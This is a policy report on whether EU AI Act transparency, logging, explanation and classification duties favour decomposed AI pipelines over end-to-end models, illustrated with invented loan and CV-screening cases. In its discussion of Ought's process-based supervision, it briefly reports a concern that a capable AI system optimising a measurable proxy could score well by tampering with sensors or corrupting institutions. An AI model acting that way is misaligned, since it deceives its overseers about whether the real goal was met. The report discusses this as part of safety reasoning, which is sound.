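# Would transparency mandates favour decomposed AI pipelines over end-to-end models?

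## Two ways to build an AI system, and why a transparency law might matter to the choice

An AI system turns raw input, such as documents or camera images, into a result that someone acts on. Developers can build one in two broad ways. They can build a decomposed pipeline, which divides the work into subtasks and gives each to a separate program or model, called a component, that passes a readable result to the next. Or they can build an end-to-end model, a single model trained as a whole to turn the raw input into the final result. Training then determines what happens in between.

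Lawmakers have begun to demand transparency from the people who build and use AI systems. These demands can range from a technical file for a regulator to a letter explaining a decision to a customer. The European Union's AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A pipeline with readable stages seems better able to meet such demands. If it is, these laws could lead some developers to choose pipelines even where a single model would perform better.

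### One loan application, handled twice

Take an invented case. An applicant asks a bank for 12,000 euros over four years and uploads three payslips, some bank statements and a form. The bank runs a pipeline with four stages:

1. *Document extraction.* A model reads the files and fills in a table. Net monthly pay was 2,450, 2,450 and 1,980 euros, and existing debts cost 310 euros a month.
2. *Income estimate.* A second component turns the pay entries into one figure, 2,293 euros a month.
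3. *Default-risk score.* A neural network trained on past loans takes the income figure and the rest of the table and puts the chance of default at 7.8 per cent.
4. *Lending rule.* Under a written rule, the bank refuses anyone whose score is above 6 per cent or whose total repayments would exceed 35 per cent of income. Repayments here would come to about 26 per cent, which is fine. The score is too high, so the answer is no.

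An intermediate output is the data one component passes to the next, and the trace is the stored record of all these steps. A loan officer with the trace can compare the extracted table with the payslips. Suppose the extraction model misread the third payslip, which shows 2,480 euros. The officer corrects the entry and reruns the later stages. Income rises to 2,460 euros, the score drops to 5.6 per cent, and the bank approves the loan.

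The trace shows the officer the inputs to the default-risk score and the result, but not why the network turned those inputs into 7.8 per cent. A component can be as opaque as any other neural network, and in this example the opaque one largely determined the decision.

An end-to-end model, which the bank trained on old applications and on whether the borrowers repaid, takes the same file and returns "no", perhaps with a confidence figure. The officer can inspect the file, the answer and the model's internal weights, which are a very large set of numbers, none of them labelled "income". If this model also misread the payslip, there is no table where the officer could spot the mistake. The officer can still change the pay figure, resubmit the file and see whether the answer changes. This gives a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the result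 to change. If the model is a language model, it can also write out reasons, but researchers have had to test separately whether those reasons report what actually produced the answer.

Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for insurance in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, using a synthetic 143-page underwriting guidebook and 635 synthetic applications from small businesses. In the simplest set-up, one language model read the application and decided whether to accept it, reject it or refer it to a human. In the most structured one, a first step sorted the applications, a second looked for missing facts, and a third worked through rules that needed several facts at once. For example, a shop that leases 12,000 square feet and uses half for groceries exceeds the guidebook's 5,000-square-foot limit for groceries. The structured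 version did best overall, and its largest gains came on cases with missing facts or several steps. Because the data are synthetic, the results can't show how accurate either design would be for a real insurer. They are more useful on transparency. The one-step version also had to return a written rationale with every decision, so both designs gave a reader something in words, but the pipeline also had separate steps that a reader could check one at a time.

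### Most systems sit somewhere in between

Both of Richardson and colleagues' set-ups ran on the same off-the-shelf language models, which is a common arrangement. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams running AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. They also surveyed the makers of 86 other deployed systems. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance, and some pipelines had more than 20 subtasks. One team automates insurance approvals for clinicians with a fixed sequence of looking up coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks. Yet 17 of the 20 teams relied on closed commercial models, and 14 did no further training. Of the surveyed systems for which the number of models was recorded, 41 per cent used just one.

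A "decomposed pipeline" is often a chain of calls to one opaque model, with readable text between the calls. It is still a pipeline in the sense that matters to the loan officer, who can read the intermediate outputs. But the components are less independent than a diagram of boxes and arrows suggests, because a weakness in the shared model may affect every stage.

Even the stage that applies the written lending rule can rely on a model. The prototype in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) uses a language model to extract machine-readable rules from a lender's policy documents, then checks individual applications against them. It caught most of the known policy exceptions, but it also raised some false alarms and tended to interpret the policy conservatively. A bank that ran its last stage this way would be applying the model's interpretation of its written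 rule.

### Where the question comes from

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun raised the possibility that law might influence how AI systems are built. They did so in a post on a broader subject for Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum according to what the developers supervise. In a process-based system, people break the task into steps they understand and supervise those steps directly. In an outcome-based system, they supervise only the final result and let optimisation adjust everything that produces it.

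This is nearly the same contrast as the one between pipelines and end-to-end models, but it concerns how a system is trained rather than how it is structured, and a system with separate parts can still be trained as a whole. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. It has three networks: one turns observations into an internal state, one predicts how an action changes that state, and one estimates the state's value and the best next move. The developers trained all three together for reward and internal consistency, so the internal state need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though a diagram of the system looks like a pipeline with a model of the world in the middle.

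The same could happen at the bank. If its engineers adjusted the extraction, income and risk components together to predict defaults as well as possible (joint training), the "income estimate" would shift towards whatever number made the final score most accurate. For a seasonal worker, that might be well below actual income. The trace would still show a figure in euros, but it would no longer be an estimate of the worker's income.

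Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred process for two reasons. First, many of the tasks they cared about, such as long-range forecasting and policy advice, have no usable outcome data because the outcomes arrive decades later or never. The second reason was safety, since any measurable outcome is a proxy for what people want, and a capable enough system will find ways to score well on the proxy, by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions if those are the easier routes. A system might avoid this if people understood what each part does and why.

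They were not confident that the process-based approach would prevail. They wrote that developers can "almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one metric. A team starts with a sensible decomposition and an overall measure of success, then tunes all the components to improve that measure until nobody can interpret a component by itself. They pointed to computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems had already displaced structured ones.

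This pattern is usually called the bitter lesson, after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, general methods that could use more computation outperformed methods built on human understanding of the problem. A decomposition is human understanding of this kind, because it reflects a belief about how the task divides. But Sutton also wrote that building in such knowledge "always helps in the short term", so the bitter lesson may matter less to a bank choosing a system for the next three years than to a research field.

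Stuhlmüller and Byun discussed law in one sentence near the end of the post, where they said that future norms and laws, "perhaps similar to existing algorithmic transparency laws", might strengthen the position of process-based systems. They named no particular law and did not explain how the effect would work.

Ought described a way for process-based systems to stay process-based without outside help. One part of the system proposes changes and another evaluates them. If a proposal adjusted some weights merely because doing so raised the overall score, the evaluator would reject it for blurring the components' roles. Ought conceded that this stability was narrow, since it protects only individual systems and assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components with a clear role and those without one.

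Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, thought such an evaluator would work but doubted that the people maintaining the system would install one, because they would face strong pressure to optimise for the final result. He thought pipelines could win through specialisation and reuse instead. To control a robot arm, for example, developers could train a single network to turn camera images into motor torques, or they could join a generic vision network to a generic action network through a shared description of objects. The generic parts are likely to be much cheaper because many applications share the cost of training them, at least as long as training costs more than running the finished models.

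K. Eric Drexler (2019) had already made a large-scale version of this case in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pictured advanced AI as a collection of services with distinct tasks, where developers test components separately and reuse them in new systems. Developers could still use end-to-end training within a service. Drexler accepted that the individual networks would probably stay opaque, but argued that people could still monitor what passes between them. The loan pipeline is a small example, with an opaque risk network between a readable table and a readable rule.

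Vendrov's objection also shows what a transparency law could contribute. Once the maintainers of a pipeline benefit from blurring its components' roles, they have no reason of their own to keep those roles clear. A legal duty might give them one, depending on what exactly the law requires.

### Four different demands

"Transparency" covers several duties, which affect system design in very different ways. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. They define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, explainability as making its workings understandable to humans, and auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation against set standards. A system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable. For example, an auditor can test a model on ten thousand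 loan files and learn a good deal about whom it turns down without seeing how the model works inside.

To see how legal demands affect the choice between the two designs, it helps to sort them by what must be provided and to whom. In the table below, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system professionally, here the bank. A post-hoc explanation is computed after the fact for a model that was not built to be readable.

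| What the law demands | Who receives it | What the loan pipeline offers | What the end-to-end model offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Authorities | Design, data and test results for each component and for the whole | Design, data and test results for one model |
| Logs | The bank, and authorities that investigate | Input, every intermediate output, final answer | Input, final answer, model version |
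| Outputs a deployer can interpret | The loan officer | The figures at each stage and the limit the applicant missed | The answer, a confidence figure, perhaps a post-hoc explanation |
| Reasons | The applicant | The rule that led to refusal, plus some account of the score | A post-hoc or counterfactual explanation |

Documentation requirements don't obviously favour the pipeline and may even count against it, because describing four components and their connections can take more pages than describing one model. If the law requires logs, the pipeline's advantage depends largely on whether they must record what happened inside the system or only its inputs and outputs. The pipeline's advantage looks greatest for the loan officer, who can trace a refusal to a misread payslip.

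It is less clear that a pipeline helps the applicant. The bank could truthfully say "Your default risk was 7.8 per cent and our limit is 6", but that is of little use to someone who wants to know what to change. The useful reason lies inside the risk network, so the bank would probably still need a post-hoc explanation of that network. A pipeline leaves less to explain, but what remains may be the part the applicant is asking about.

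### When a mandate would favour the pipeline

Four conditions have to hold together before a transparency mandate gives decomposition an advantage.

1. The mandate asks about the system's internal workings. A duty to publish error rates, or to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, leaves the designs level.
2. A decomposed design meets the demand better or more cheaply. Vendrov doubted that this holds as systems grow. Given a model optimised for a known outcome in a known environment, Vendrov expected to predict its failures better than those of an equally good human-written program thousands of lines long.
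3. Regulators refuse the substitutes. If a post-hoc explanation, a counterfactual or a batch of outside tests satisfies the law, the owner of an end-to-end model can buy compliance and carry on.
4. The saving exceeds what the pipeline costs in performance.

The last condition is simple arithmetic. Write *V* for the yearly value of a design to the bank, after the costs of building and running it, and *C* for the yearly cost of making it comply. The bank prefers the pipeline when

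*C*(end-to-end) − *C*(pipeline) > *V*(end-to-end) − *V*(pipeline).

Suppose a bank's end-to-end model spots bad loans better than its pipeline and is worth 600,000 euros a year more. Compliance costs 10,000 euros for the pipeline and 50,000 for the end-to-end model, mostly for explanation software. Choosing the pipeline would save only 40,000 euros in compliance costs, so the bank keeps the end-to-end model. If the regulator instead rejects the software and forbids lending decisions without a readable record of the steps, the end-to-end model can't comply at any price, and the bank switches, provided the pipeline is still worth running. The size of the saving therefore depends heavily on which substitutes for such a record the regulator accepts. If the pipeline is already worth more to the bank, the bank will choose it with or without the law. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed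 had chosen structured workflows for control and reliability, so the popularity of pipelines alone is poor evidence that mandates work.

The rest of this report takes these conditions in order. It first covers what the laws require and what regulators have accepted, then whether decomposition meets those requirements, then how well end-to-end models can comply by other means, and finally the costs.

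## What the EU AI Act requires providers to document and explain

The EU AI Act places its strictest transparency duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a machine, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. These purposes include hiring, education and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but a system that scores loan applicants would normally count as high-risk.

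Most of the duties fall on the provider, the body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. The bank in the loan example built its own system, so it would be both provider and deployer. From here on, the example will instead be a software company that builds the system and sells it to the bank, because this makes the provider's duties easier to separate from the deployer's.

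### What the authorities can read

Before selling the system, the company must write technical documentation, which it must then keep up to date. Article 11, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires this documentation to let national authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that check products against EU rules) assess whether the system complies. The contents listed in Annex IV include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and how the software components "build on or feed into each other".

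The documentation duty therefore covers a system's internal workings, but only at the level of design. Annex IV does not require the company to explain an individual refusal. The pipeline's file would cover the extraction model, the income calculation, the risk network, the lending rule and the connections between them. The end-to-end model's file would cover one network, the old loan files used to train it, and the goal of predicting repayment.

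Annex IV's reference to "the relevance of the different parameters" looks awkward for any neural network, because taken literally it could mean explaining millions of weights. Schnurr (2025) makes clear in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, that this would be pointless. The billions of numbers in a language model specify it completely, but knowing them does little to help anyone understand it. An account of the main inputs and settings is presumably enough.

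The file also has to record any trade-offs the company made in choosing technical solutions to meet the high-risk requirements. A company that chose an opaque network because it was more accurate would have to record that reason. This puts some pressure on the company, since an authority may read its reasons and disagree. But the requirement to record trade-offs implies that some are allowed.

Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Amendments in 2026 extended this option to somewhat larger companies. The form should reduce the paperwork for both designs, and therefore the extra work of describing four components instead of one.

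### What the logs have to contain

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The bank would keep the logs it controls.

Article 12 sets a minimum list of log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The list covers the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list doesn't include intermediate outputs. The end-to-end loan model could probably comply by storing each application, the answer, the time and the model version. The pipeline could store the same things and discard its intermediate outputs, so Article 12 doesn't clearly require the provider to keep the trace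 that makes the pipeline useful to a loan officer.

An authority could interpret the logging requirement more strictly, because the logs must give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". It might argue that the extracted table belongs in the log because nobody can detect a recurring misreading of payslips from a list of refusals. This would impose a new duty mainly on the pipeline, since the end-to-end model has no such table to store and an authority would have to go much further to make the company build one.

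*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs record too little about high-risk work that people and AI do together. But the missing information is mostly about the people: who delegated what to whom, whether anyone exercised oversight, and how they cleared up misunderstandings. A bank could add all of this to the logs of either loan system.

### What the loan officer receives

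Article 13 requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that it is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to understand its output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

Two entries in the instructions deal directly with explanation, and both are required only "where applicable". The company has to describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and it has to give the bank information for interpreting that output. If the end-to-end model has no explanation feature, the company may have nothing to report under the first entry.

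In its instructions, the company could still tell the loan officer that answers given with 80 per cent confidence were right about 80 per cent of the time in testing, that the model did worse on self-employed applicants, and that nobody should use it for business loans. For the pipeline, the instructions would also define the figures at each stage, including whether "income" covers overtime.

Article 14, on human oversight, also requires providers to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of something to take into account.

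The pipeline has a practical advantage here, because the officer can spot an anomaly such as a misread payslip in the extracted table. With the end-to-end model, the bank would have to organise oversight differently, perhaps by having staff assess a sample of refusals from scratch. That would take staff time and catch only some of the errors. But it would still be oversight, and Article 14 doesn't require officers to be able to see the model's intermediate steps.

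### Does the Act forbid opaque models?

No article expressly forbids opaque models or requires interpretable ones. If such a duty exists, it most likely comes from the opening paragraph of Article 13, and there is a serious argument for reading that paragraph this way. It governs how providers design and develop a system, and since a separate paragraph already requires instructions for use, the design duty should require something more. The opening paragraph also lacks the qualifier "where applicable". Recital 72, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, says that one aim of the transparency rules is to help deployers "to understand how the AI system works".

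Nannini (2024), in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, says the law requires high-risk systems to be explainable by design. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) goes further and argues that the Act promotes transparency by design over post-hoc explanation. If authorities took that view, an end-to-end model with explanation software attached might not comply. But the argument assumes that human operators must be able to understand how a system works. Article 14 refers instead to the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", and operators can know where a system fails without knowing how it works.

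Even a fairly demanding interpretation of the Act can allow post-hoc methods. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the Act into a list of technical checks and treats Article 13 as covering a system's decision-making logic. One check is for local interpretability, which concerns individual results. The owner of an end-to-end model can use two of the techniques the paper gives as examples: feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result, and surrogate models, which imitate an opaque model with a simpler one.

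The main case on the other side comes from *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, by Panigutti, Hamon, Hupont and colleagues (2023) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It concludes that the Act would not force providers to replace opaque models or add explanation methods to them, and that documentation and human oversight are the main ways to meet the Act's aims. Nannini recounts its example of exam-proctoring software, which watches candidates for signs of cheating. There, thorough documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures could satisfy the transparency and oversight duties without explanation tools or a transparent model.

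Panigutti and colleagues analysed the Commission's draft, and lawmakers revised Article 13 before adopting the Act. But Schnurr reached much the same conclusion from the final text. He distinguishes understanding how a system works in general from understanding why it produced a particular output. He argues that general information can usually satisfy the Act because it helps people infer why the system produced a given result. Providers would need an interpretable model or post-hoc explanations only in cases where a severe risk can't be controlled otherwise.

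Schnurr's reasons are partly practical. Interpretable models are often less accurate, and post-hoc explanations can be wrong about what the model did, so a general duty to use one or the other might make some systems worse. He suggests that telling people how uncertain a result is would sometimes reduce the risk more than explaining the result. Amazon and Microsoft, which would both benefit from a lenient reading, were among the organisations that supported the project behind his paper, although CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents.

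On balance, the lenient reading fits the text better. Article 13 requires only "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency, so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. A loan officer can use a well-tested risk score sensibly without following the network's calculations, much as a doctor can use a blood test without following the chemistry. Still, the argument from the design duty is strong enough that an authority could insist on more in a particular field, and Schnurr's position allows for that.

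In *Get Your Act Together*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) suggest examining which design decisions help or hinder the kind of transparency the law is meant to achieve. They think it is a mistake to treat its transparency requirements as engineering instructions. On this view, readable pipeline stages could count in a provider's favour without being compulsory. They also raise a problem with adding explanation tools to opaque models. Many of these tools are AI systems under the draft Act's definition, and it is unclear whether an assessor should treat the tool and the model as one system or two.

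The loan pipeline might not benefit even if the strict reading prevailed. Schnurr sets out several levels of interpretability from the technical literature. One of them, "decomposability", requires that a person can understand every part of a model, including its inputs, parameters and calculations. The loan pipeline fails this test despite having separate stages, because its risk network is opaque. A short decision tree would pass, and so would a simple logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to give a probability. Either can be a single model with no separate stages. Schnurr also warns that the processing around a model can make a system's output harder to interpret. A duty to use interpretable models would therefore favour simple models, and would favour pipelines only if their components were simple too.

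### The accuracy duty

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifetime. It doesn't concern the system's internal workings, so whichever design the company sold, it would give the authorities its test results and state the expected accuracy in the instructions it gave the bank.

This duty could sometimes disadvantage the pipeline. The Act sets no accuracy threshold, but Schnurr proposes that a system should do at least as well as the average human at the same task, or as well as an ordinary non-AI system if one that outperforms humans is commonly used. Where other AI systems are the established state of the art, Schnurr would include them in the comparison too, but not exceptional ones.

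Suppose the pipeline catches 70 per cent of bad loans, human underwriters catch 65 per cent and a new end-to-end model catches 78 per cent (all invented figures, with equal numbers of good applicants refused). Under Schnurr's proposal, the pipeline passes while the end-to-end model is new. If such models become the industry standard, the readable pipeline would be compared with them and might no longer be accurate enough. An authority could still accept it, since the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy, but the provider would have to defend it.

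### What the refused applicant receives

The original proposal contained no right to an explanation of an individual decision. CERRE's *AI Explainability* (2022) pointed out this gap, giving "Why was my loan denied?" as one example of a question the draft left unanswered. According to Nannini, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed a right to explanation in September 2022. The Council, which represents the member states, left it out of its position that November. Parliament included it in its negotiating position in 2023, and it became Article 86.

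Article 86 gives affected people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The explanations must cover the part that the system played in reaching the decision, as well as "the main elements of the decision taken". Several limits apply:

- The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III. Critical infrastructure is excluded, even though it is on the list, and so are systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product.
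- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law can make exceptions.
- The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere.

The last limit may matter a lot for loans. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 adds little in practice because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already covers much of what it requires.

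Where Article 86 does apply, the bank, as deployer, must give the explanation, not the software company. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) connects this to the provider's duties, since a deployer could base its explanation to the affected person on the information it receives under Article 13. A bank that buys an opaque model with thin instructions will have little information to base an explanation on.

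Sources disagree on how much explanation the applicant can expect. Schnurr reads the right as covering the AI system's role in the procedure, not an explanation of its output. On that reading, the bank might need to write only that a system assessed the file and recommended refusal, and that an officer reviewed the recommendation. The consumer organisation BEUC asks for more, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

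Schnurr gives little weight to the phrase "the main elements of the decision taken". If the officer had independent reasons for refusing, the bank can state them whichever system it uses. If the officer simply followed the system's output, the main elements would seem to be whatever drove that output.

The pipeline helps applicants spot factual errors. A default risk of 7.8 per cent means little to an applicant, but someone who earned 2,460 euros a month can see that an income estimate of 2,293 is wrong and object as soon as they read it in the refusal letter. The end-to-end model produces no income figure, so the bank can't disclose the misreading even if it wants to. A counterfactual explanation might show what would have changed the answer without revealing that the model had misread a payslip. If BEUC's interpretation prevails, this would be the best argument under the Act for readable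 stages, though it would apply mainly to factual errors and much less to the opaque judgement about risk.

### General-purpose models and AI notices

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that many pipelines call at every stage. As Nannini summarises the rules, makers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of models that pose systemic risks have further duties, including evaluating the models and reporting incidents. Under Annex XI, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the technical documentation starts with a general description of the model, including its intended tasks.

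These duties require a model's maker to document the model, but not to explain why it gave a particular answer. If the loan company used an off-the-shelf language model to read payslips, it could use the maker's documents in its own Annex IV file, but they wouldn't explain why the model read 2,480 as 1,980.

Article 50 is more limited still. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and to give notice of some other uses, such as emotion recognition. If the bank took loan applications through a chatbot, it would have to tell applicants they were dealing with an AI system, whether the chatbot passed their applications to a pipeline or to an end-to-end model.

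### When the duties start

The general-purpose model rules and Article 50 already apply, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, but EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists 8 July as the date of signature, which is also the date in the official title. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.

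Because of the delay, no authority has yet enforced Articles 11 to 15 or Article 86 against a high-risk system, so the competing interpretations of Article 13 are in effect predictions about what authorities and courts will accept.

Technical standards could settle much of the dispute before then. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has requested and then listed in the Official Journal), its system is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The regulation's preamble cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 there was only one standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

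Schnurr recommends separate guidelines or standards for each field, which could specify where an interpretable model is necessary and where post-hoc explanations are enough. Such a standard for credit could affect the choice between the two loan systems more than Article 13 does. Without one, the software company has to describe in its Annex IV file how it meets the transparency duty, and it can't be sure the authorities will agree.

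## How the AI Act treats a system split into parts

The high-risk duties give a company a reason to consider how it divides its product, because a single pipeline component often does only the limited work that Article 6(3) exempts. The extraction model in the loan example, for instance, only fills in a table. If the software company could treat that model as a separate system, the strict rules would cover only the later stages. An end-to-end model has no component that the company could separate in this way.

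### The Article 6(3) filter

The exemption, often called the filter, is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, sets out four conditions. A system can qualify if its provider intends it to do any one of these things:

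- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve the result of work a person has already finished, such as a drafted text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it (for example, a check for anomalies in a teacher's grading);
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

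A system that profiles people can never use the filter. Profiling, a term the Act takes from the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation or performance at work. A default-risk score is profiling, so rearranging the loan pipeline would not exempt its third stage. The filter applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, not to AI in regulated products.

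Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), they should write down the system's purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why it does no profiling. They must do this before selling the system or putting it into service, and must also register it in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept it and shortened the form. In return, neither the provider nor the deployer has any of the high-risk duties. Because a short document spares them so much work, what counts as a separate system matters a lot.

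### One system or several?

Article 6 doesn't settle whether a chain of components is one AI system or several. In paragraph 75 of its draft, the European Commission proposes treating several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission writes that "split architectures are assessed as a whole" so that nobody can avoid the rules through system design. A module that would be exempt by itself loses the exemption inside such a system. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions towards a high-risk purpose.

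The misread payslip shows why the Commission might want this rule. In the loan pipeline, one wrong figure in the table made from the documents turned an approval into a refusal, yet the Act's preamble gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. In the SCHUFA case, decided under the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice had similar worries about splitting a score from a decision.

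Under paragraph 76, procedural or preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt only if they are "genuinely separable" from it and don't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. A separate contract or server would presumably not exempt a component whose output goes straight into a score.

Section 2.7.4 of the draft also covers circumvention, but it deals with enforcement. National authorities can re-examine a provider's classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

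A vendor could contest paragraph 75 because profiling is the only express exception to the filter in Article 6(3), and the draft in effect adds another for parts of larger systems. The draft also rules out any separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions, which seems to help a vendor whose component plainly meets one of them. The Commission would probably reply that the "AI system" that has to meet the condition is the whole chain. This reading is more convincing, because otherwise a provider could exempt most of a decision system by splitting it into small enough parts, even though the Act ties the exemption to not influencing decisions.

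None of this is settled law. The European Commission describes the guidelines as its own interpretation, and such guidelines don't bind the courts. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out on 19 May. According to the Commission's web page accompanying the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation was due to run until 23 July, with formal adoption to follow. There was still no sign of a final version in late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed a draft template for impact assessments among the fortnight's developments, but no final classification guidelines.

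### A CV-screening pipeline, part by part

The European Commission gives many examples from hiring. Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for a store manager job. Its software converts the files to text, extracts each applicant's skills, ranks the applicants and drafts letters to them.

**File conversion** is the easiest component to exempt if the retailer uses it alone. The draft treats converting file formats as a possible preparatory task, so the vendor has a good claim to an exemption if recruiters then read the CVs and choose for themselves. In the pipeline, though, the converted text goes to the ranking model. A converter that garbles two-column CVs would push those applicants down the list, so under paragraph 75 the converter is part of the high-risk system.

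Whether **skill extraction** is exempt depends first on what the component outputs. Copying "Spanish, B2" from a CV or putting a degree into a standard category involves no judgement. One of the draft's examples of an exempt system organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. If the extractor turns "ran a team of six" into "leadership: 8 out of 10", it is evaluating the applicant, which probably amounts to profiling. Even a purely factual extractor would lose its exemption once its output fed the ranking.

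The searchable database also resembles a tool that the Commission gives as an example of a high-risk system. Recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and technical skills, and the tool searches CV databases and websites for matching people and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for "retail, five years" may get a very similar result. The difference seems to be whether the system itself selects the candidates, but a vendor would have trouble knowing how sophisticated the search can be before the system counts as high-risk.

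No arrangement exempts the ranking part, because it evaluates people and its output shapes who gets an interview. Letting recruiters override the ranking doesn't help, since under the draft a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement.

The draft has no example of a tool that writes decision letters. Its closest examples are automatic acknowledgement emails and interview scheduling, both exempt as narrow procedural tasks. If a recruiter has already decided and the tool only puts the decision into words, the retailer's vendor could argue that the tool is exempt for the same reason, since its output doesn't affect the selection. That argument is much weaker if the software writes 380 rejections from the ranking and sends them without anyone checking, because the two components then carry out the decision together. It would also be weaker if recruiters decided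 by reading the unsent letters, because a proposed rejection is in effect a recommendation.

The factual skill extractor can be exempt when a person assesses the applicants and high-risk when a ranking model does. A retailer that wants to stay outside the high-risk rules could keep the converter and the extractor and have its staff do the ranking. Any exemption would then come from using less AI in the decision rather than from splitting the software.

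### When the parts come from different suppliers

Pipelines make it easy to buy components from several companies, which raises the question of who has the provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), another CERRE paper, explains how Article 25 assigns them. Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it that filters job applicants. Even if it doesn't alter the underlying model, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it changed the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk before.

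The original supplier must then cooperate by providing information, reasonable technical access and other help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph of the Act, which has no equivalent opt-out, requires companies that supply components or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and access the provider needs to comply. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses would still have to provide this information and access if someone built its system into a high-risk product.

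A vendor that buys all four components of the CV pipeline may need four such agreements, and each must cover enough for the vendor to write the technical file described in the previous section. A vendor that trains a single model itself has fewer suppliers to deal with. A vendor that calls one outside model at every stage also needs fewer agreements, but it depends heavily on what that supplier will disclose.

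If the retailer buys three tools from three vendors and connects them, it may take on a provider's duties itself. Each vendor may have classified its own tool correctly, but if the connected tools count as one high-risk system, that system must have a provider, and none of the vendors has sold it. The retailer is the most likely candidate, as the bank was when it built its own loan system, although Schnurr treats the division of responsibility in such chains as an open question. A company that does not want those duties would have good reason to buy a finished product, whatever its internal design.

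### Replacing one component

The provider of a high-risk system already on the market must assess its conformity again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the new provider.

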